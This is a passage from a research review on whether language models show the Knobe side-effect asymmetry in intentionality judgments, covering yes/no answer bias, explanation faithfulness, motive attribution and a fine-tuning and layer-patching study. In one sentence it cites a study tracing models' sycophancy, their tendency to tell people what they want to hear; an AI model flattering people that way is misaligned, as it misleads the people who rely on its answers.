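A model that fails to name a source may still have learned from it. GPT-OSS-120b could have picked up from hundreds of articles that people call this kind of harm intentional but not this kind of help, without being able to connect the story to Knobe. The recognition results also come from only two models.

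The comparison with the economic game is less informative than it seems. To reproduce the game's results, a model has to produce a realistic range of amounts, and knowing what the researchers concluded doesn't help much with that. For the chairman result, it only has to give the majority answer to each version, which it could do by remembering the finding. Liu and colleagues are right that memorising a conclusion is different from reproducing how people's answers are distributed, but their score doesn't require a human-like distribution in the chairman experiment.

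They acknowledge that the checks don't rule out every way earlier exposure could affect the answers. They add that any benefit from exposure would raise the models' scores, so the real gap between models and people could only be larger than reported. This supports their general claim that models are poor substitutes for participants. For Knobe's experiment, where the scores are high, the same reasoning means that earlier exposure may have produced some of the success.

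New stories would be a better test, as long as people answered them too. If a model showed the asymmetry only for the chairman story and close copies of it, memory would be the most likely explanation. Memory would be a much less likely explanation if the size of the model's asymmetry varied from story to story as it does in people.

### The tendency to answer "no"

Another problem is that Almeida and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both asked yes-or-no questions about intention, and models may favor one answer regardless of the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded. For example, someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it might ask a model either "Should I quit?" or "Should I stay?" Answering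 "no" to one implies "yes" to the other, but the models often said "no" to both.

According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people judging everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. For the four models in the study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, it ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

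The tendency probably comes from fine-tuning. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the pretrained version or in one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. It isn't limited to moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had models classify texts and found that they leaned towards "no" whether that answer meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

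In Knobe's experiment, "yes" means "intentionally" in both versions, so a tendency to say "no" makes both the harm and the help seem less intentional. If the tendency is equally strong for both stories, it can't create an asymmetry where a model has none. But it can widen or narrow an existing one, depending on how the model would answer without it.

If the tendency divides the odds of a "yes" by four, a model that would otherwise have given Knobe's percentages, 82% for harm and 23% for help, would answer "yes" 53% and 7% of the time. Its gap would shrink from 59 points to 46. A model that would otherwise have answered "yes" 97% and 68% of the time would do so 89% and 35% of the time, and its gap would grow from 29 points to 54. The odds ratio is about 15 for all four pairs of percentages, so it is a better measure than the gap here, as long as the answers aren't uniform.

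A tendency to say "no" can't explain why GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional, but it might help explain why they never called the help intentional, if they were otherwise uncertain. It might also have reduced how often Llama 2 answered "yes" for harm. However, Almeida and colleagues told the models to answer yes-or-no questions with 1 or 0, so a preference for the word "no" might not have had its usual effect.

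A model may answer "no" because it favours the word itself, the option's place in the list, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by asking ten models about moral dilemmas in every combination of opposite wordings and orders, first with "yes" and "no" as the options and then with neutral labels such as A and B. The study used 1.35 million answers and measured bias on a scale from −1, the strongest possible pull towards "no", to 1, the strongest towards "yes".

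Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had an overall lean of −0.91. Most of this (−0.70) came from the word "no" and the rest from its position, and the model showed no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna had an overall lean of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards accepting the proposal. In the chairman study, a pull like Luna's would raise the number of "intentionally" answers for both harm and help, even if the options were labelled A and B.

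The bias therefore differs from model to model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no" on questions of logic. No single correction will work for all of them, so researchers have to measure the bias in each model they test.

To do this for side effects, a study could ask half of the time whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and otherwise whether it is false that he did so, with the options in both orders. Asking whether he did it *unintentionally* would be less suitable, because someone might think that an effect he foresaw but didn't care about was neither intentional nor unintentional.

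Huang also had models state their verdicts in their own words, then had other models classify the answers. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The verdicts also broadly matched the numerical ratings that the same models had given.

### The newest models

No one seems to have published results on how the strongest models of late 2026 judge the side-effect stories. Several of the models Liu and colleagues tested are the smaller, cheaper members of their families. The researchers found that the more expensive models were no better overall at reproducing human results, but their comparison covered all 12 experiments and is a poor basis for predicting how a much newer model would judge the chairman.

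The closest evidence is Huang, Lu and Cai's *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5, in six languages on up to 105 short stories involving possible wrongdoing. It collected 1.1 million replies. Each question appeared in two opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right.

When asked plain yes-or-no questions, every model, including the newer ones, leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, models were about 22 percentage points less likely to judge an act wrong when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. But each model judged largely the same stories more harshly than others whether it answered with "yes" or "no", with a letter or in a sentence. If the same is true of side effects, the difference between how often a model calls harmful and helpful ones intentional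 is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

Models also still give uniform answers. For a given combination of model, language and story, all the clear verdicts agreed 81% of the time when the model replied in a free sentence, and 49% of the time when it chose between two lettered statements. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because many of the stories describe obvious wrongs or perfectly acceptable acts, and there were few replies per story. But it suggests that asking for a verdict in the model's own words, which avoids the bias towards "no", may make the answers even less varied than people's.

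## Whether models reach those answers for human reasons

A language model could reach the usual answers about the chairman in several ways. It might weigh what he knew and how little he cared, as people seem to do. It might have learned to expect "intentionally" next to words for harm, or it might have learned the published finding itself. Each of these would lead it to call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, so we can't tell from its verdicts on the original story which one produced them. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the question either.

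### What a model's explanation can show

An explanation can be plausible (sound reasonable to people) without being faithful (accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer). *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier research, some of which found low faithfulness across models.

Researchers usually can't observe how a model reaches its answer, so they use its inputs and outputs to test whether its explanations are faithful. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that staying late seems generous. A researcher inserts the word "secretly". If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy.

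Knobe's two stories already provide a test of this kind, because changing "help" to "harm" reverses some models' answers every time. If a model explains its "yes" in the harm story only by saying that the chairman knew what would happen and went ahead, the explanation fails the test, because the same is true in the help story. An explanation that cites the harm passes, but it doesn't show whether the harm matters because it deserves blame, breaks a norm or counts as a cost. Accounts of the human asymmetry mostly agree that changing "help" to "harm" makes the difference, but they disagree about why.

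A more detailed explanation might help if we could trust it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their answer would change, then checked whether it did. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size, which is encouraging for large models. The method would also suit side effects. For example, if a model cites the chairman's indifference, its verdict should change when he regrets the harm.

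Other results are less encouraging. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which used 640 dilemmas about which group of people to save, models cited duties more when they gave their reasons before deciding and consequences more when they gave them afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary from run to run, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.

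Models can also give different reasons from people even when they reach the same verdicts. Machidon and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the grounds that people and models gave for ethical judgments. In cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the most advanced models and 55.8% for open ones). People tended to consider whether the excuse bore on the duty, while models tended to condemn the whole situation. Because these are stated grounds, they show that models justify verdicts differently from people, but not necessarily that they reach them differently.

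### The same ranking, different motives

Another approach is to ask for several related judgments and check whether they are related in the way people's are. Wu and Dreher (2026) did this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper.

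Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The motives were duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague. Wu and Dreher collected the same ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, with 200 simulated respondents for each ending and each sample's version of the story.

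Most models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's character, with silence at the bottom and reporting to the hospital or the authorities at the top. In the comparison with the smaller sample, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, but this agreement did not extend to the motives.

| Rating | Change in people's ratings | Range of change across five models |
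|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

*Change in the average rating when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, in scale points, for the sample of 125 people and the matching model runs.*

Every model saw more desire to help others in a physician who reported the fraud than in one who kept quiet, but people did not. People saw more hostility in the physician who reported it, while three of the five models saw less. Across the whole study, the models rated the desire to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 higher, but they rated self-interest 0.91 lower and hostility 1.07 lower.

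People who saw more hostility in the physician thought worse of the physician's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher warn that the ratings came from a single response, so they can't show that people or models first work out a motive and then judge the character. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons. The agreement about character is less impressive than the correlations suggest, because each correlation compares only four averages. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically.

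In a follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found that four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also gave lower ratings for hostility and self-interest and higher ratings for desire to help, so the pattern is not limited to older models. In Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, the low hostility ratings matched a weak internal signal, but the ratings for duty and helping others were higher than the internal signal would suggest.

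Wu and Shi also compared free-text explanations from people and Gemma, using a similar story about an insurance employee. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on the ending, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%. With an equally long sentence about moving an armchair, the figure was 7% or less. Gemma could therefore attribute malice, but rarely did so unless the story supplied a reason.

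This matters for the chairman case because readers of the harm story tend to think he has some desire to harm the environment, which may be part of why they call the harm intentional. A model that infers less malice than people do could still give the same verdict for a different reason. However, most people approve of exposing fraud, and the chairman's dismissive remark may lead a model to infer malice, as the grudge did. Researchers could test this by asking models to rate both the chairman's desire to harm the environment and his intention.

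### How hard someone tried and how much they did

People and models also differ in how they divide responsibility within a team. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each has a strength, the most force they can exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force at least equals the box's weight.

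Suppose Ann has a strength of 5 and uses 60% of it, while Ben has a strength of 10 and uses 30%. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 7. In cases like this, people blame Ben more, since he tried less hard. He could also have made up the shortfall more easily, by raising his effort to 40%, while Ann would have needed 80%. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini blamed such contestants about equally, because they had contributed the same force.

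Xiang and colleagues compared the answers to 55 such cases with seven formulas for assigning responsibility. The formula closest to people's answers combined each contestant's effort with the chance that a different effort by either contestant would have changed the result. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on force.

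| Model | Outcome | Correlation with people | Correlation with force formula | Correlation with combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Failure | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | Success | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | Failure | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Success | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from failures. For successes, the two formulas fit the models about equally well, and the combined formula fits GPT-4o slightly better. Testing only successes would have shown strong agreement with people and little sign that the models use a different method.

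The same group extended the test to ten models in *Actual or counterfactual?*, adding models from Meta and Alibaba. Larger models' judgments about failures were closer to people's, but an account based on force still fit most models' judgments best. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to blame the contestant who had lifted harder.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that people value effort partly because it reveals a desire to contribute. If models generally give signs of what someone wants less weight than results, the chairman's regret should lower their intentionality ratings less than it lowers people's. But the models in both studies are now old, and blaming someone for a failed lift is different from judging whether they acted intentionally. A reliance on force can't explain the asymmetry itself, since the chairman does as much to bring about the help as the harm.

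### Whether GPT-4o understands minds consistently

Most explanations of the human asymmetry assume that people have a theory of mind, a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to action. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o has one by checking whether its judgments were consistent with one another, even if they differed from people's.

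In the first task, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The prompt describes what each container holds, what the character thinks it holds and which fruits the character likes. GPT-4o then predicts which container the character will open. Across all 243 combinations, its predictions most closely matched a set of rules that accounts for beliefs, desires and the effort of walking.

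The second task has the same logical structure, but with film genres instead of fruits and waiting instead of walking. The character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. If GPT-4o applied one general theory, its answers in the first task should closely predict its answers in the second, but the correlation was only 0.48. When Muchovej and colleagues asked it to infer the character's beliefs and desires from the choice, its answers about beliefs matched well across the two tasks (0.78), but its answers about desires hardly matched (0.18).

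They also checked whether the inferences matched the predictions within each task. If GPT-4o infers from a choice that someone likes action films, it should predict the same choice when told that the person likes them. It often didn't. They conclude that its social skill does not come from a consistent theory of mind.

The weak result for desires is the most relevant to the chairman, because several accounts of the human asymmetry depend on how readers judge his attitude. But the two tasks may be less equivalent than the test requires, since a sensible person might happily walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but refuse to wait 85 extra minutes for a favourite genre. The test deliberately doesn't use human answers as the standard, so it doesn't show how consistent people would be. It also covers only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested in November 2024, and is weak evidence about the much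 stronger models of late 2026.

An earlier comparison, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), dealt more directly with side effects. People rated harm as more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's ratings correlated positively with people's, but the two models agreed with each other less about intention (0.30) than about permissibility (0.63). All the outcomes were harmful, so the study couldn't test the asymmetry.

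### Tests that could separate the explanations

Explanations of the human asymmetry predict different answers when the story or the questions change, and these predictions can be tested on models too. If a model's answers changed in the same way as people's, that would rule out many other explanations of its answers, though it wouldn't prove that the model reasons as people do.

Suppose that the manager of a bus company changes a route to save fuel and says that she cares about nothing else. She knows that the change will have a side effect, which differs between versions of the story:

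- **Fumes:** more, or less, exhaust will drift into a school.
- **Unjust law:** the new route will break, or comply with, a law that keeps a persecuted minority out of the town centre.
- **Mere cost:** the company's income from advertisements on its buses will fall, or rise, slightly.

| Explanation | Unjust law | Mere cost | Fumes, with "knowingly" offered | Fumes, with blame asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
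| Wish to blame | Complying is more intentional | Little difference | Asymmetry stays | Stays or grows |
| Reluctance to excuse | Complying is more intentional | Little difference | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Expected attitude (Knobe) | Depends on whose expectations count | Loss is more intentional | Stays | Stays |
| Broken norm (Holton; Uttich and Lombrozo) | Breaking is more intentional | Little difference | Stays | Stays |
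| Cost (Machery) | Breaking is more intentional if she risks a penalty | Loss is more intentional | Stays | Stays |
| Word association | Breaking is more intentional | Little difference | Stays | Stays |

No one seems to have published any of these four tests with side-effect stories on language models. Some related experiments give hints about what to expect and what could go wrong.

If a model answers "yes" to every harm story and "no" to every help story, its measured asymmetry cannot increase, and a moderate decrease may not show. Researchers could instead use a rating scale and record the probability of each rating, as Xiang and colleagues did. A model that gives 5 a probability of 40% and 10 a probability of 60% then gets a score of 8, whichever number it would have printed.

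People said that the executive in Nazi Germany violated the racial law intentionally far more often than they said he fulfilled it intentionally. If a model showed the opposite pattern for the bus manager, this would suggest that blame drives its answers. The usual human pattern would be harder to interpret, because models react strongly to words about rules. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), GPT-4o judged that 6% of the sentences in one set expressed an obligation. Adding words such as "must" raised this to 99%, and even negated forms of those words raised it to 89%. The bus story therefore also needs a version that describes what the authorities do to buses that take the new route, without using words such as "law" or "must".

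Lower advertising income is only a cost to the company and hurts nobody outside it, so the manager deserves little blame for it. People still showed the asymmetry in the similar New Jersey sales case. Phelan and Sarkissian examine another pair of stories, from Machery, in which a man diverts a runaway trolley to save five workmen. The side effect is that another workman dies in one story and that a dog survives in the other. Most people thought both side effects appropriate, yet 56% said that he caused the death intentionally and only 23% said that he saved the dog intentionally. This difference may not come from the side effects alone, however, because the man says that he doesn't care in the dog story but not in the other.

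Machery's account also leaves open whose view determines what counts as a cost. Phelan and Sarkissian point out that if it is the reader's, the account is hard to distinguish from the idea that people respond to bad outcomes in general. A version of the bus story in which the manager is pleased about the lost income could separate the two explanations. That version should make clear that she has no duty to protect the income, because otherwise losing it would also break a norm.

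The nearest evidence from models concerns negligence. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models' judgments, like people's, changed much more in response to information about what others normally do than to information about economic costs. This slightly favours norms over costs. But *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that 14 models used a shared internal pathway for moral and non-moral judgments of good and bad, so they might plausibly treat a mere cost much like a moral harm.

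Offering a model the word "knowingly" as well as "intentionally" tests whether it says "intentionally" only because it has no other way to condemn the manager. The test shouldn't make the model choose a single best word, because it could choose "knowingly" even if it also considers "intentionally" acceptable.

The four statements given to people in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* (Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler) would work better. If a model is only reluctant to excuse the manager, it should prefer the statement that she was responsible but did not act intentionally. But that preference wouldn't prove that the model is only reluctant to excuse her, because the wording may lead a model, like a person, to read "intentionally" more narrowly.

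The order of questions about blame and intention can help separate two explanations of the asymmetry. If a model says "yes" to avoid excusing the manager, letting it blame her first should make it less likely to say "yes". If blame distorts its judgment, asking about blame first should leave the asymmetry unchanged or increase it. But a model's first answer becomes part of the text it uses to produce the second. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that earlier answers can influence later ones for reasons that differ between models, versions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

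Researchers can control for this in ways that are impossible with people. They can ask about blame and intention in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other. They can also insert a blame rating that the model did not choose. If its answer about intention follows the inserted rating regardless of the story, the model is probably just staying consistent with the earlier text.

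*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) pushed models' internal activations towards something like anger while the models judged cases of negligence. Blame tended to rise when the models reasoned before answering, but without that reasoning the effect could weaken, disappear or reverse. Repeating the experiment with side effects would show whether judgments of intention rise along with blame.

Existing results on the chairman don't show whether question order matters, because Almeida and colleagues always asked their models about blame or praise first. Liu and colleagues also asked both kinds of question in their chairman experiment, but scored only the answers about intention. The blame ratings could still show whether, within the harm story, models that give higher ratings are also more likely to answer "intentionally". The human benchmark is less clear for praise. *A New Angle on the Knobe Effect*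 (Hindriks, Douven and Singmann, 2016) found that intentionality judgments correlated with blame but not with praise, whereas the German survey found a link with both.

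## Where in training the asymmetry appears

Researchers can also look for the source of a model's verdicts by asking it the same questions before and after fine-tuning. If the pretrained model already shows the asymmetry, it presumably learned it from human writing. If only the fine-tuned version shows it, fine-tuning either created the asymmetry or brought out a tendency the model already had.

Only one study seems to have used side-effect stories to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Its main result, that the asymmetry is much stronger after fine-tuning, is better supported than its explanation of that result.

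### Eighty stories, before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli used the 80 stories that Ngo and colleagues had written for human participants, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one of the harmful stories, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care how it affects them. The researchers prompted the models to rate whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' death, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

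The main comparison covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, where "8B" means about 8 billion weights. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model rated all 80 stories 283 times, to match the size of one of Ngo and colleagues' human samples. To make the answers vary, the researchers drew sampling temperatures at random between 0.85 and 1.15.

If r(i, t) is the rating of story i in run t, the average for the harm condition is

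μ_harm = (1/283) × Σ_t [(1/40) × Σ_i r(i, t)]

where i covers the 40 harmful stories and t the 283 runs. The average for the help condition, μ_help, uses the 40 helpful stories in the same way, and the asymmetry score is μ_harm − μ_help. Raimondi and colleagues then repeated the test with two smaller models and a larger one.

| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Pretrained: score | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: score |
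|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The asymmetry grew after fine-tuning in all six pairs of models, by at least 1.3 points, which sampling error can't explain. The tiny p-values mean little, though, because the statistical analysis treats the 283 runs as if they were 283 participants.

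### How the scores compare with people's

The human figures come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a score of 3.15. With so few people, the margin of error is roughly half a point either way. But the score is probably about right, because Zucchelli and colleagues' undistracted participants scored the equivalent of 3.0 on the same scale.

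Only the two larger Gemma models clearly exceed the human score. The smallest Gemma model almost matches people on both kinds of story, while the Llama and Mistral scores are about half the human score. The models rated all 80 stories but people rated only 20, so a fairer comparison would use only those 20.

Five of the six fine-tuned models rated helpful side effects as more intentional than people did. Four of them gave averages above the midpoint of 5, on the intentional side, while the human average was slightly below it. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's average by 4.5 points for harm and 2.8 for help, so much of the change was a general move towards "intentional". Perhaps fine-tuned models tend to treat anything an agent knowingly causes as intentional, and rate harm higher still.

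Gemma 27B is the exception, because its help average fell after fine-tuning, and this matters for the claim that larger models show a stronger asymmetry. Gemma's asymmetry score rose with size, from 3.08 to 3.83 to 6.07, and Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to absorb abstract moral ideas. But the 9B and 27B models rated harm almost the same, both close to the maximum. The 27B model's score is higher only because it rated help 2.3 points lower. It may have been better at noticing that the agent wasn't trying to help.

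The asymmetry is no larger in the bigger of the two Llama models, although the two come from different releases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for three biases known from research on human decisions and reasoning. When it compared two sizes of the same fine-tuned model, the larger had a stronger bias on three of the five measures and a weaker one on the other two.

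### Whether the pretrained models could answer at all

A pretrained model might score near zero because it judges harm and help alike, or because pretrained models don't reliably answer questions or give sensible ratings. Itzhak and colleagues found that their pretrained models kept generating questions, so they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers instead of letting the models write freely. For the same reason, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, began every training sequence with a stage that teaches the model to reply with an option's number.

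The pretrained models' ratings of the side-effect stories look very noisy. A program that chose each rating at random from the eleven possible numbers would average about 5 for both kinds of story, and its average over 40 stories would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.50. For the three main pretrained models, the standard deviation was between 0.59 and 0.62. This comparison is rough, because anything that shifts all the answers in one run, such as a change of temperature, also makes the averages vary more. But it suggests that many of the ratings may have had little to do with the stories.

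Noise of this kind would hide an asymmetry. Suppose a pretrained model based its rating on the story one time in ten and gave a random number otherwise. If the ratings based on the story differed by 3 points between harm and help, as people's do, the model's score would be only 0.3, close to the 0.24 for the pretrained Llama 8B. With 283 runs, the sampling error of these scores is about 0.1, so the small positive scores of Llama 8B and Gemma 9B probably reflect some response to the stories.

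A near-zero score therefore means little unless the same model can tell clear cases apart. The researchers could have checked this by adding stories in which someone plainly wanted the outcome and others in which it was an accident. If a pretrained model rated both alike, its ratings would not measure intention. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear through 741 saved stages of training. It includes a similar check, marking a model as "hollow" at any stage where it fails questions with known answers.

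Researchers can also show a pretrained model a few examples of the format before testing it. Itzhak and colleagues did this with unrelated questions, such as whether the model would prefer a white or a black shirt. Most pretrained models still showed little bias, but Mistral 7B was an exception when tested for the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, its bias rose from 0.03 without examples to 0.31 with them. Once it had seen how to answer, the pretrained model was about as biased as the fine-tuned Mistral, which had scored 0.29 without examples.

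Raimondi and colleagues' second argument that pretrained models lack the asymmetry is based on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They averaged the activations separately for the harmful and helpful stories, then took the difference at each layer. The pretrained models showed almost no difference at any layer, while the fine-tuned ones showed large differences, mainly in the middle and later layers.

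But pretrained models do distinguish moral content in other tests. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a later version of Mistral 7B. They looked for directions in the activations that correspond to five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, and checked whether each direction separated Reddit posts expressing that concern from other posts. The directions did so for every concern in every pretrained model, although some of the differences were slight. Fine-tuning strengthened the separation in some models and weakened it in others.

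Given Yu and colleagues' results, the pretrained version of Llama is probably sensitive to whether a gadget kills babies. But they did not study side effects, so a pretrained model may still fail to use moral information when it judges intention.

### How layer patching works

Raimondi and colleagues used layer patching to find where the asymmetry lies inside the fine-tuned models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which takes the activations from the layer below, adds its own results and passes them on. The model then converts the final activations into scores for the next token. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions have the same layers and read the same tokens, so activations from one can be inserted into the other.

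Patching at layer 20, for example, works like this:

1. Give a story to the pretrained model and save its activations after layer 20.
2. Give the same story to the fine-tuned model, but replace its activations after layer 20 with the saved ones.
3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the asymmetry score.

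The researchers repeated the procedure for every layer. At the layer where patching worked best, the score fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. They conclude that a small set of middle and later layers holds the asymmetry, and that patching can remove it without retraining.

The patching result doesn't support the conclusion about location. Patching the activations after layer 20 replaces everything the first 20 layers have computed, which in effect creates a hybrid of the pretrained model's first 20 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. Patching after the last layer would leave almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, so the score would have to be close to the pretrained model's. A low score at a late layer is therefore expected whichever layers fine-tuning changed.

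If the hybrid still judges the stories sensibly, its low score shows that the fine-tuned upper layers can't produce the asymmetry from the pretrained model's activations alone. To test a single layer, researchers would have to replace only what that layer adds. They could also patch the fine-tuned model's activations into the pretrained one to see whether the asymmetry appears.

It is also unclear whether the hybrids' ratings still depended on the stories. In Llama and Gemma, patching brought the score below that of the pretrained model that supplied the activations (0.24 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemma). This may be partly because the paper reports the lowest score from any layer, which favours layers that scored low by chance. But a hybrid that gave every story the same rating would also score zero. The algorithm described in the paper takes one rating per story, so Gemma's patched score of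 0.03 would amount to a total difference of one point across 40 harmful and 40 helpful stories. The average ratings for harm and help after patching would help to settle this, but the paper gives only the difference between them.

### What else patching changed

Raimondi and colleagues checked whether patching had damaged the models by running them on four standard tests. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They call patching a "surgical intervention" with "only minor regressions around 1%".

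| Test | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +0.3 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| MMLU | −3.7 | +5.9 | −2.3 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.7 | −9.8 | −4.8 |
| Average | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

*Change in accuracy from the fine-tuned to the patched model, in percentage points.*

The figure of about 1% is for the averages, in which gains on some benchmarks cancel losses on others. Mistral's average hardly changed, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by almost ten points. Llama lost nearly four points on MMLU.

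Patching also tended to move benchmark scores back towards those of the pretrained models, as one would expect from a hybrid of the pretrained and fine-tuned versions. It removed about 80% of the 4.7 points that Llama had gained on MMLU from fine-tuning, and about three-quarters of Mistral's gain on TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning had lowered Mistral's MMLU score, and patching reversed almost all of that loss. Llama, however, kept most of its improvement on TruthfulQA. Patching is therefore much less specific to the asymmetry than a targeted intervention would be.

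### Amplified, revealed or newly learned

Raimondi and colleagues think that pretraining leaves an asymmetry that hardly shows in a model's answers, and that fine-tuning amplifies it by training the model towards responses that people approve of. They point to similar findings about other biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, the original GPT-3 showed no certainty effect (0.00), but two later OpenAI models scored 0.24 and 0.67. The second had also been trained on human preferences. OpenAI has not published exactly how the two later models differ, so this is only weak evidence that preference training added to the bias.

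In a follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) looked more closely at where such biases start. They took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and fine-tuned each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated this three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining should show similar biases if pretraining creates them, and models fine-tuned on the same instructions should do so if the instructions create them.

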